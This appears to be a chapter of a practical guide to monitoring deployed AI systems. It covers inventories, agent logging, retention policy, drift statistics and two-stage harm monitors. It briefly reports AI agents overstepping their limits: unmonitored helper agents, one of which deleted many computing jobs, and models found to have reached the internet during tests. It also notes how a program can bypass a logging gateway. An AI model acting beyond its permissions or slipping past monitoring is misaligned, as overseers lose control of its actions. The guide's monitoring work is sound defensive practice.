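For example, the larger group that owns the retailer lists 40 AI systems in its inventory. Its engineers use network and API key records to compile a second list, of systems that call an outside supplier's model. This list has 30 systems, 24 of which are also in the inventory.

The other six are running without an inventory entry. Someone must take ownership of each one or switch it off.

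The remaining 16 inventory entries have no match. Their owners report that 12 run on the group's own servers, so they never call an outside model, and that the other four shut down months ago. Asking the owner before deleting an entry is worthwhile because a system that seems inactive may have moved to a new supplier.

The group now knows of 42 live systems, of which 30 call outside models and 12 run on its own servers. It can also estimate how many it hasn't found. The inventory contained 24 of the 30 systems that call outside models, or 80 per cent. If it also contains 80 per cent of the systems on the group's own servers, there are 15 of those, and three have not been found. The total would then be about 45, of which the inventory covered 36.

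The true total is probably higher than the estimate. Someone who sets up a model on a spare server needs no contract or key, so they have less reason to tell anyone. The second list also misses any systems staff use on their own phones. The group would learn more from scanning its servers than from refining the estimate.

### Personal accounts and added features

If someone on the complaints team pastes a customer's letter into a chatbot on a personal phone, no search of company records will reveal it. Blocking chatbots on company computers may move more of this use to phones.

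The retailer will probably learn more by asking staff what they use and promising not to punish honest answers. It can then offer an approved tool that does the same job. Until staff switch, the inventory can list the practice itself ("staff draft replies with outside chatbots") and mark it as unmonitored.

Company accounts make records possible. For example, Anthropic stores transcripts of some sessions on staff computers for six years by default, and organisations can set a different period, according to its *API and data retention*. Six years is a long time to keep what an employee typed to an assistant, so an organisation should choose the period deliberately.

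AI features in existing software are harder to notice because nobody decides to deploy them. The helpdesk program that the retailer has used for years might start to summarise complaints and rank them by urgency, with no change to its contract, login or network address. Whoever owns the program should check each major update for AI features and, where the settings allow it, keep new ones off until someone has reviewed them. A feature that ranks complaints should have its own entry, since a bad ranking could leave an urgent one unread. Spelling correction and similar features can share one entry.

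### Agents that start other agents

An agent can start other agents. The complaints agent might start one helper to examine a photograph of a damaged table and another to check the delivery record. Each may run for only a few seconds, so a weekly search will miss it. The inventory should list the kinds of helper an agent may start, and the logs should identify each one that runs.

Each running agent can be given a unique code, called an agent identifier. Each log record should include the agent's identifier, its inventory entry, the identifier of the agent that started it, and the person the task was started for. A reviewer can then trace a wrong refund, for example, back through two helper agents to the customer's original message.

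Agents should not use an employee's login. If the complaints agent works through Maria's account, the payment log will show that Maria paid the refund, and nobody will be able to tell her work from the agent's.

The scheme fails if a helper can start without an identifier. It is safer to let agents start helpers only through a launcher, a small program that assigns the identifier, turns on logging and gives the helper no more permissions than its parent. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) describes a case in which staff learned of some unmonitored helpers only after one had deleted many computing jobs.

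### What a trace should contain

The stock forecaster makes one calculation at a time, so its trace is short. The complaints agent may take twenty steps to settle one complaint, and a reviewer needs to see every one.

| What to record | Stock forecaster | Complaints agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Inventory entry, forecast number | Inventory entry, task number, agent identifiers, customer |
| Versions | Model, data preparation code | Model, instructions, refund policy, tools |
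| Input | The exact values the model received | Customer's messages, documents the agent retrieved |
| Steps | Usually none | Each tool call, its settings, its result, any approval or block |
| Output | Forecast and its margin of error | Each reply and each payment |
| Time | When it made the forecast | Start and end of every step |
| Later outcome | Actual sales | Corrected refunds, reopened complaints |

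The forecasting system's log must record the input values the model received, because the source data may change. If someone later corrects last month's sales figures, an engineer who looks them up will see numbers the model never received. The outcome arrives weeks after the forecast, and the engineer uses the forecast's ID number to match them.

For the agent, the settings and results of tool calls matter most. A reviewer needs to know the order, the amount and whether the payment went through, so a log entry that says only "Refund tool used" is little help. The trace also needs the version of the refund policy the agent had, so that a reviewer can tell whether the agent broke the policy or correctly followed an outdated one.

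Some data, such as card numbers and addresses, should never enter the log. The software can replace them with codes before storing a record. If it uses the same code for the same customer each time, a reviewer can still see that one person has claimed six refunds.

### Where to collect the records

A gateway is a server through which an organisation routes all its calls to AI models. It can record every prompt and reply in one format, even for applications whose developers added no logging. But it records only what passes to and from the model. If an agent requests a refund and the payment system pays it twice, the gateway's record shows one normal request. A program with its own API key can also bypass the gateway, unless the network blocks direct connections to the model.

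Logging inside the application adds business details, such as the order number and whether a manager reversed the refund. But it depends on each team writing the logging code well, and teams tend to choose different names and leave out different steps.

Software on the host, the machine where the system runs, can record which programs start, which network addresses they contact and which files change. This is especially useful for agents that write and run code, because it records what their commands did. The records reveal little about why an agent ran those commands, and the retailer can't install the software on a vendor's servers.

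The retailer should log the complaints agent at both the gateway and the application, and compare those logs with the payment system's records. A refund without a matching trace means some logging has failed or something other than the agent is issuing refunds.

Joining these records is easiest when the first service creates a task number and every later service passes it on. Outside services often don't pass it on, so an engineer has to match records by order number and time, which requires accurate clocks. If the agent's clock runs two minutes fast, the refund can seem to come before the request. For federal systems in general, OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) requires agencies to synchronise their clocks with a single traceable time source.

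OMB also tells agencies to use their inventories of hardware and software to check whether their logs cover everything. It defines four levels of progress above zero. At the third, the inventory must contain at least 90 per cent of a system's hardware and software, and the required logs must be available for at least 90 per cent of the items in the inventory. An agency can therefore reach this level with logs for only 81 per cent of the system's hardware and software. At the first level, the minimums are 70 and 50 per cent, so logs may cover as little as 35 per cent. An organisation that reports only the share of its listed AI systems with logs will likewise overstate its coverage if the list is incomplete.

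### A common format for AI records

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the records that software produces. It calls the record of one step a span and a set of linked spans a trace. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* sets out shared names for AI records, so that a monitor can read logs from different teams and suppliers. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers each call to a model, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for creating an agent, invoking one, running a workflow and executing a tool.

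According to OpenObserve, a vendor of monitoring software, the core fields include the operation, the supplier, the amount of text in and out, the model that the software requested and the model that produced the response. A change in the model that produced the response can explain why an agent's behaviour changed on a day when the retailer altered nothing.

By default, though, the standard fields leave out the text of prompts and replies, because it often contains personal information. An organisation that accepts the default gets a good record of cost and speed, but not the text a monitor would need to detect improper promises.

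The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, reported that they had the status "Development" in May 2026, and TrueFoundry, another vendor, warns against assuming that the names are final. OpenObserve considers the parts for chat mature, but OpenTelemetry's own page on model calls is labeled "Development".

One OpenTelemetry release renamed the field that holds the supplier's name. A monitor that searches for the old name will find nothing in the new records, and may show zero problems without an error. OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing tools not to switch versions by default, so one company's logs may well contain both names. The company should store the version with each record and run a seeded test after every upgrade.

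### What each company can see

A model's developer cannot monitor conversations it never receives. When customers use Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own managed service, the cloud company processes the data, and any retained records stay in its environment. Suppose the retailer's agent comes from a small provider that uses a model on such a service. The small provider has the agent's instructions and tool calls, the cloud company may have the prompts, and the model's developer knows what changed in the latest version. To trace one bad refund, the retailer might need records from all three. The contract should state who must hand over traces and how quickly.

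Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the AI company does not store their prompts or the model's replies after answering. Anthropic, for example, still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it can know that a request was flagged without having the text needed to check whether the flag was right. Some features also fall outside the arrangement, such as Anthropic's service for large batches of requests, which stores data for 29 days.

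Zero retention limits only the supplier's records, so a deployer such as the retailer can still log every conversation itself. Anthropic also offers to export OpenTelemetry records to a storage service the customer chooses. A deployer that has zero retention and keeps no log of its own has no records to examine after a failure.

When a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can be downloaded, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the supplier's involvement. The developer receives no prompts and cannot switch off a harmful version. The organisation that runs the model can log everything, but no outside company will notice if it doesn't. This use also won't appear on an AI supplier's bill or in traffic to its address. Better signs of it are purchases of graphics processors, very large files on servers and downloads from sites that host models.

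### How long to keep conversations

Logs need to be kept for longer than it takes to notice a fault. If the recruitment tool starts rejecting older applicants in January and nobody notices until June, a 30-day log won't show how the problem began. OMB's baseline for federal security logs is six months in searchable form and a year in an archive. OMB's own scale is looser, since an agency can reach the third level with three months of searchable logs. But OMB withdrew its 2021 logging rules partly because keeping vast quantities of data without a clear use had proved impractical and too costly for most agencies.

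AI suppliers also keep conversations to detect misuse by their customers or by people who have stolen a customer's access. OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days by default when businesses connect their software to its models, but approved customers can have their content left out of the logs. Anthropic offers similar exemptions for most of its models, but since 9 June 2026 it has generally required 30 days' retention for the most capable ones, even for customers who otherwise have zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks, such as espionage campaigns, become visible only across many requests.

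Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation could come from an honest security engineer, and a monitor that keeps no record of past conversations can't connect the two.

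Retention can also protect the customer. According to rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts or keys against the customer's own systems and staff. It reports that Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. I find this argument more persuasive because the company that gives up some privacy also benefits.

There is less evidence for 30 days in particular. In its explanations to customers, Anthropic calls for "a meaningful period of time" but doesn't compare 30 days with seven or 90. Sholto Douglas, a member of its technical staff, wrote that anomalies are much easier to detect over "hours or days" of behaviour, according to The Stack. That might justify a shorter period. Anthropic also expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar one. Its willingness to accept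 that risk suggests that it takes the threat seriously, but doesn't indicate whether the policy catches many attacks.

The privacy objection is that stored conversations can leak and some customers have no right to share them. Law firms hold privileged documents, and banks hold information that could move markets. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests on one of the models because storing the conversations would have exposed its private questions.

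Anthropic's safeguards reduce the risk. By default its staff cannot read the retained text. Only approved reviewers can open it, for example after a conversation is flagged, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic automatically deletes the text after 30 days but may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. A customer whose conversation is flagged by mistake can therefore lose much of the protection of the 30-day limit.

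One way to reduce this conflict is to study patterns without having people read conversations. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool in which a language model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and the model describes each group without personal details. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size. In 2025 Anthropic used Clio for its Economic Index, a study of how people use AI at work. The method can show, for example, whether many customers have started asking about a new kind of refund. It is much worse at finding a single dangerous conversation, because the minimum size that protects privacy can hide rare cases. It also requires access to the conversations.

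The newer designs leave customers in control of the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing in August. It uses automated systems to look for patterns across related conversations, which stay in storage the customer controls or are encrypted with keys only the customer has. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a suspected problem but does not see the text, even after a flag. Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers. It similarly lets customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts, and it sends flags directly to their staff.

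These designs address much of the objection from businesses, but they make the monitors harder to check. If the supplier's staff can't read flagged conversations, they depend on customers to report which flags were false. If the misuse comes from the customer's own management, the people who receive the full alert may not want to act on it, though OpenAI can still act on the limited signal it receives. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

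OpenAI's position is also closer to Anthropic's than the August announcement suggested. Under its documentation, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models after giving written notice. In some of those cases, its staff may read content that classifiers have flagged.

Customer-controlled storage changes little for the people who write to the complaints agent, since the retailer holds their messages either way. The retailer should tell these people that it keeps their conversations, let only a few trained reviewers open the conversations, and delete the text on a fixed date. It could keep full traces for six months and then only the refund amounts, versions and flags, which are enough to show when a fault began.

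## Detecting drift and falling performance

With a full inventory and good logs, the retailer can look up what any of its AI systems did on a given day. To find out whether a system is getting worse, it has to compare the system's outputs with something else, ideally the correct answers. These often arrive months late or never, so much of the work on drift consists of finding substitutes for them.

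The problem is easiest to see in an ordinary predictive model. Suppose the retailer starts selling furniture on instalments and uses a model to estimate each applicant's chance of default, defined as missing three payments within a year.

### Changes in inputs and changes in what they mean

Suppose the model has correctly learned that 5 per cent of returning customers default and 20 per cent of new ones do. At launch, one applicant in five is new, so 8 per cent of all applicants will default.

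An advertising campaign then brings in more new customers, until they are half of the applicants. The inputs have changed, but the model is still accurate for both kinds of customer, so it correctly predicts that defaults will rise to 12.5 per cent. If the retailer tracks only the share of applicants who repay, it sees a fall from 92 to 87.5 per cent because the applicants are riskier. A campaign aimed at returning customers would have raised that share.

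Now suppose the mix of applicants stays the same, but living costs rise and 30 per cent of new customers default. This time the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed. The model still estimates 20 per cent for new customers, which is too low for all of them. No check on the inputs will reveal this, because the applicants look the same as before.

A good model can therefore remain as good as it was when its inputs change, but its estimates must get worse when the relation between inputs and outcome changes. Its yes-or-no decisions may not change, though. If the retailer refuses anyone above 15 per cent, it refuses new customers in either case. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) uses the usual names, covariate shift for a change in inputs and concept drift for a change in the relation. It adds label shift,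 in which the outcome itself becomes more or less common.

Input drift is still worth investigating because real models are wrong about some people, and new inputs often come from the kinds of people a model has seen least. Many drift alarms turn out to be harmless. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes one at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation that uses a model to choose chronic patients for nursing follow-up. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in the recorded values of one blood test. The test carried little weight in the model, but the same shift in a more important input could have changed patients' scores.

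Sometimes the meaning of an input changes. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender checks the whole population for a marketing campaign, everyone gains an enquiry and the model newly rates many people as high risk, though nobody's finances have changed.

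### The population stability index

Banks often measure input drift with the population stability index (PSI). An engineer divides the model's scores, or one of its inputs, into bands and compares the share of people in each band at launch (e, for expected) with the share now (a, for actual):

PSI = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For the instalment model:

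| Score band | Share at launch (e) | Share now (a) | (a − e) × ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × 0.405 = 0.041 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × −0.223 = 0.022 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

The two factors always have the same sign, so a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another.

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small one, and anything higher a substantial one. The retailer's 0.063 would therefore count as no substantial change, but as du Pisanie and colleagues point out, these thresholds stay the same however many people or bands the calculation uses. With three bands and 100 recent applicants, a stable population would produce a PSI of 0.06 or more about one time in 20. With three bands and 10,000 applicants, chance would rarely push the PSI above 0.001, so 0.063 would be clear evidence of a real change.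 With ten bands and 100 applicants, the PSI would exceed 0.1 roughly a third of the time even if the population were stable. If a band is empty now but wasn't at launch, the PSI is infinite.

Engineers can set a better threshold by simulation. They draw random samples of the right size from the launch shares, calculate the PSI for each, and use the value that only 5 per cent of them exceed. A PSI above this threshold is unlikely to come from sampling variation alone. To judge whether the change is large enough to matter, du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a simpler measure, the overlap, which is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each band. If the smaller shares are 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the overlap is 90 per cent, so nine-tenths of the distribution is where it was.

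The inputs are worth checking as well as the final score. If changes in one input raise applicants' scores while changes in another lower them, the scores can look stable even though the applicants have changed a great deal.

### Statistical tests and false alarms

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common way to compare two samples, such as last year's scores and this month's. It measures the largest gap between their cumulative shares. At launch, 20 per cent of applicants were in the low band and 50 per cent were in the low or middle band. Those shares are now 30 and 60 per cent, so the largest gap is 10 percentage points. The engineer then calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.

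The test works badly on very large samples because it detects differences too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50 to 50.5 per cent. Chance would produce such a gap only 0.15 per cent of the time, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, even though the change would matter to very few lenders.

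A sequential test updates its evidence with every new case, so it suits systems that run all day. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) applied one such test, the risk-adjusted CUSUM (cumulative sum), to two commercial AI tools that read chest X-rays. For each X-ray, a simple model estimates how likely the tool is to report a given abnormality in a patient of that age and sex. The test then compares the evidence that the tool is behaving as before with the evidence that the odds of a positive report have doubled.

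If the expected chance of a positive report is 10 per cent, doubling the odds raises it to about 18 per cent. A positive report is then 1.8 times as likely if the odds have doubled, and the chart adds the logarithm of that ratio, 0.60, to a running total. A negative report subtracts about 0.10. In the usual version the total never drops below zero, so months of normal operation can't mask a new fault. While the tool works normally, the total keeps falling back. If positives become much more common, it climbs until it crosses a limit. Luis and colleagues set the limit by simulating 5,000 runs with no drift and choosing a value that about 5 per cent of them crossed.

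They found few signs of drift in one of their two hospital groups. They could not report drift results for the other because the platform had deleted that group's raw data after 30 days, before anyone extracted it.

A 5 per cent significance level produces frequent false alarms when an organisation runs many tests. If the retailer checks 40 measures every day at that level, it should expect two false alarms a day, and if the measures are independent there is an 87 per cent chance of at least one. It could divide the 5 per cent by 40 and test each measure at 0.125 per cent, but it would still have false alarms on up to 18 days a year, and real changes would be harder to detect. It would do better to drop measures that nobody would act on, set a minimum size of change that matters, and wait for a weak signal to persist for a few days before alerting anyone.

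### When correct answers come late or never

The retailer may wait up to a year after the model's estimate to learn whether a customer has defaulted. Hospitals usually wait less. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) gives the typical delay for each of four deployed clinical systems: 1 to 3 days for transfers to intensive care, 3 to 14 days for sepsis, 7 to 30 days for bad outcomes after a scan, and 2 to 8 weeks for a confirmed diagnosis. Practitioners also told Rao and colleagues at NIST that missing outcomes were one of the barriers they faced.

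One remedy is to pay experts to supply correct answers for a random sample. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers tools that would report X-rays as normal without a radiologist seeing them. Hospitals would then lose their usual audits, which compare one reader's report with another's, and staff report too few incidents to make up for the loss. The paper suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI called normal. This would reveal missed disease, but finding false positives would require a second sample from the X-rays the AI called abnormal.

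The cases that experts review have to be a random sample. If reviewers choose the cases that look odd, they will learn little about the mistakes the AI makes confidently. The experts also have to be right, and they have to judge each case before they see the AI's answer. With 200 cases and an accuracy of about 92 per cent, the margin of error is nearly four percentage points either way. Rare failures need far larger samples.

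If the retailer refuses an applicant, it never learns whether that person would have repaid, and no expert can supply the answer. The instalment model could therefore wrongly reject new customers for years while its record on approved customers looked excellent. The only direct check is to lend to a small random sample of the applicants the model would reject, and accept the losses.

Another approach estimates performance from the model's own probabilities, without needing the correct answers. The retailer can average these probabilities to predict the share of applicants who will default. When the advertising campaign brought in new customers, this would have given the correct figure of 12.5 per cent. When living costs rose, it would have given 8 per cent, while the true figure was 10. The method assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same, so it fails when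 that relation changes, which is the type of drift that always does damage.

A team can also compare the system with other models. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* for software that looks for bleeding in the brain. On 2,919 scans, they used a group of other models to sort the software's answers by how much confidence they deserved. This method doesn't need access to the inside of a commercial product, but it assumes that the models make different mistakes. If a new scanner causes them all to make the same mistake, the comparison won't reveal it.

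### Failures that an average hides

Suppose 95 per cent of the retailer's applicants live in cities and the rest on islands with slow post, and the model is right about 90 per cent of each group. A year later it is right about 91 per cent of city applicants and only 71 per cent of islanders, but its overall accuracy is still 90 per cent.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, found large differences of this kind in past records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted death in hospital within two weeks. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who dies as higher risk than one who survives, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When one hospital changed how often it ordered a blood test used mainly for heart failure, AUROC fell by 0.26 among patients with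 diseases of the nervous system and by 0.12 among those with respiratory diseases. Few people would have expected a change in heart testing to affect predictions for neurology patients. Yet when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a different heart test, the monitor detected no shift.

That is a good reason to report performance for every group large enough to measure, including groups where nobody expects it to fall. This multiplies the number of tests, and figures for small groups are noisy, so reviewers should examine the cases behind a sudden drop before anyone changes the model.

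Subasri and colleagues could detect shifts without knowing who had died, by comparing the model's outputs over a moving 14-day window with its earlier outputs. They also simulated updating the model whenever the monitor detected a shift, and report that this raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic. That gain is hard to believe, because it implies that the old model scored at most 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, although it had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main diagnosis groups.

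### What studies of deployed hospital systems found

The best-known older case is the Epic sepsis model, which many US hospitals adopted before outside researchers found that it performed poorly in routine use. More recent studies follow systems over several years. The largest covers a US Veterans Health Administration model that estimates a patient's chance of hospital admission or death within 90 days.

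In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the algorithm's scores for more than 5 million veterans a year from 2016 to 2020, almost 28 million observations, and compared them with the veterans' later outcomes. They treated the highest-scoring tenth as flagged.

Accuracy was about 89.9 per cent in both the first year and the last, but the share of flagged veterans who were later admitted or died fell from 18.3 to 14.3 per cent, which meant about 18,000 more false positives. The drop did not show in the accuracy figure because the model correctly left about 88 per cent of all veterans unflagged.

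The published rates suggest that the model remained about as good at finding sick people. It flagged about 48 per cent of those who went on to be admitted or die in both the first year and the last. But these outcomes became rarer, falling from 3.8 to 3.0 per cent of veterans, largely during the pandemic. A model that always flags a tenth of patients must then produce more false positives, which accounts for nearly all of the decline.

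The decline still mattered because officials use the flagged group to track how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care. Among flagged veterans who received it, the share of false positives rose from 61 per cent in 2018 to 69 per cent in 2020. The model's risk estimates had also become unreliable for the patients at highest risk. Kolla and colleagues found this in old records, so their work is strong evidence that drift happens at scale but weaker evidence that a live monitor would have caught it. They did not measure how much the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed.

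Kopanitsa followed the four clinical systems for 18 to 24 months without any changes to the models. In the system that predicts when ward patients will deteriorate, AUROC fell only from 0.82 before launch to 0.81 in the first six months, then to 0.78. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, worsened sooner. Its slope should be 1, and a lower value means that the model exaggerates the differences in risk between patients. The slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then to 0.71. A team that watched only AUROC would have seen almost no change in the first six months. In the system that works from scans, however, AUROC fell early, from 0.86 to 0.83.

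Missing and late inputs, such as laboratory results still pending when the model ran, were much more strongly linked to worsening calibration than changes in patients' demographics were. They also rose before or alongside the decline. This is the more useful finding, because any organisation can count missing inputs every day without waiting for outcomes. But this was a retrospective study of unnamed systems by one author at one Russian centre, and it establishes only an association.

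Sometimes performance measures move in opposite directions. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model from 2016 and 2017 on emergency patients from the next six years. AUROC rose from 0.860 to an average of 0.875, while the average daily error in the number of beds it predicted grew from 0.04 to 7.42. A hospital might be satisfied with such a model for deciding whom to see first but would have a problem using it to plan beds, so the choice of measure should depend on how people use the output.

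### Chatbots and agents

The complaints agent writes free text, and several replies are often acceptable, so the retailer can't simply count correct answers. It can start with a fixed test set. Staff choose 200 past complaints, agree on the right outcome for each, and run them every week through a copy of the agent that cannot pay out money. Outputs vary, so they run each complaint several times. Because the complaints stay the same, a lasting fall in the score must come from the model, its instructions, the refund policy or a tool. When the policy changes, staff have to update the expected outcomes.

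A fixed test set can't detect a change in the customers. If none of the 200 complaints mentions the retailer's new mattresses, the score will stay high however badly the agent handles complaints about them. The retailer therefore also needs to grade a random sample of real conversations each week, using the same grading questions every time. If a language model does the grading, a new version of that model can move the scores while the agent stays the same. Regrading a fixed batch of old conversations every month will reveal this.

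User corrections cost little to collect and arrive quickly. The retailer can count reopened complaints, refunds that staff reverse and requests for a human. But these corrections come from an unrepresentative group. According to Rao and colleagues, attendees at NIST's workshops warned that people ignore automated requests for feedback or answer mainly when unhappy.

A fall in corrections is also ambiguous. Luis and colleagues asked eight clinical readers to accept or reject the X-ray tools' findings in ten sessions over three months. At one site, readers agreed with the AI more often over time, although neither vendor had updated its tool. The researchers suspect automation bias, the habit of accepting what a machine suggests. So if the retailer's staff reverse fewer refunds each month, the agent may be improving or the staff may have stopped checking.

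### When the supplier changes the model

The retailer rents its language model, and the supplier can change it without notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible changes, including further training, replacement with a smaller model that imitates the original, compressed weights, and a new system prompt (standing instructions that customers may not see). The model's name can stay the same through all of them, so a version field in the log is not enough to detect them.

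*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap check. It sends a model the letter "x" and asks for one token, which is a word or piece of a word. Some suppliers also return the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the check compares the averages of two sets of readings. It then repeatedly shuffles all the readings into two random groups and compares their averages. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the differences between shuffled groups, the system has probably changed.

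Researchers checked 189 model services from ten suppliers every hour for more than four months. At a 5 per cent significance level, the roughly 375,000 comparisons would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms. The researchers therefore counted only jumps that were at least 12 standard deviations above a service's recent average and met a minimum absolute size. This left 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at the hosting company Fireworks to zero across 19 OpenAI services. All but three of the changes affected models with downloadable weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable.

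No supplier confirmed any of the 37 changes. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of the companies about the earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The strict threshold makes it unlikely that many of the 37 are due to chance, but a real change is not necessarily harmful. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the way the software decoded them into text seems to have changed.

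Hourly checks of this kind cost about 14 cents a year per service at one OpenAI model's prices, against $146 and $332 for two methods that compare the text of replies. An earlier project that ran a standard test on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. But only 23 per cent of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on a large marketplace returned the probabilities. For the others, *You've Changed* (2025) applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to samples of generated text, which any customer can collect.

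For the retailer, a lightweight check works best as a trigger for further testing. When it detects a change, an engineer runs the fixed test set that day instead of waiting for the weekly run, and records the date in the agent's inventory entry. If wrong refunds turn up a month later, the reviewer can start looking from that date.

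## Reviewing conversations and agent actions for harm

Checks for drift work on averages, so they can easily miss a single bad conversation. If the complaints agent sends one customer's address to a stranger, the weekly scores will barely move. The agent handles 10,000 conversations a month, far more than staff can read, so the retailer needs software to choose which ones they should read.

The software has to look for several kinds of problems. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. A system that talks to the public also has to handle customers who want to misuse it.

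### From traffic to a decision

Suppose a customer writes that a €180 lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund to a different card from the one used to buy it. The agent agrees and sends the money. The retailer's blocking rule allows the payment because it matches the lamp's price and is below the agent's €200 limit. But the refund policy allows refunds only to the original card, since a thief using someone else's account would want the money sent elsewhere.

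A small classifier scores every exchange (one message, with the agent's reply and actions) for signs of harm. It gives this one a high score and flags it. The classifier takes little compute, partly because it processes one exchange at a time and without the refund policy, so it also flags many harmless messages that mention bank cards.

A larger language model then reads the whole trace of each flagged task alongside the policy. It drops the flags that have an innocent explanation and summarises the rest. Here it notes the new card and a login from an unfamiliar device that morning, and puts the case near the top of the queue.

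A reviewer opens the trace, checks the payment record and decides the refund is probably theft. She asks the payment company to recall the money, locks the account until its owner gets in touch, and removes the agent's permission to pay new cards. Then she searches older traces for other refunds to new cards.

The same approach works for searching old records. Anthropic used it on about 481 million transcripts, mostly to find out whether models had reached the internet during tests and training. The first scan searched for simple signs, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. Finding them is a useful check on the search but a weak test of its recall, because staff already knew what those incidents looked like.

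### Why most flags are false

Suppose a larger company's agents produce 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its first monitor has a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. It flags 90 of the harmful exchanges and 9,999 of the harmless ones, so only about one flagged exchange in 112 is harmful.

In general:

share of flags that are true = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

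Here r is recall, f is the false positive rate and p is the share of exchanges that are harmful, in this case 0.0001. Because p is small, most flags are false. Perfect recall would add ten true flags and leave the queue about as long as before. For half the flags to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009 per cent, or 90 false flags among the million exchanges.

A second stage is usually easier to build than a monitor that accurate. Suppose it removes 95 per cent of the false flags and keeps 80 per cent of the true ones:

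| Point in the process | Harmful exchanges | Harmless exchanges | Share harmful | Reading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% | 83,333 hours |
| After the first monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| After the second stage | 72 | 500 | 12.6% | 48 hours |

The work shrinks from about 21 weeks of one person's time to a little over one week. Using the strong monitor only as a second stage also saves computing costs. If the cheap monitor costs 0.1 cents per exchange and the strong one 5 cents, running the strong one on everything costs €50,000. Running the cheap one on everything and the strong one only on the exchanges it flags costs about €1,500.

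The second stage also discards 18 true flags, which lowers the share of harmful exchanges found from 90 per cent to 72 per cent. A company that quotes only the first monitor's figure is therefore overstating the share its reviewers will see.

Multiplying 90 by 80 per cent gives the combined recall only if the company measured the 80 per cent on exchanges that the first monitor had flagged. If it measured the second stage on harmful exchanges in general, the combined recall could be anywhere from 70 to 80 per cent. It would be 80 per cent if the second stage also misses everything the first monitor misses, and 70 per cent if the two miss entirely different exchanges.

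### Stopping an action or reviewing it afterwards

A blocking monitor could have held the lamp refund before any money moved, whereas an offline monitor would find it later, when recovering the money depends on the payment company. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) relies on offline monitoring for actions whose effects staff can reverse, or whose damage is small compared with the value of catching the behaviour, and describes it as unsuitable for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

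The retailer should not simply block everything suspicious, because a blocking monitor makes the agent wait. The monitor therefore has to be fast, which usually means using a smaller model that reads less. Its mistakes also affect customers. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, a blocking monitor on the million exchanges would interrupt about 10,000 harmless ones. An offline monitor's mistakes only waste reviewers' time, and it can spend several minutes on a trace, including the part that came after the suspicious action.

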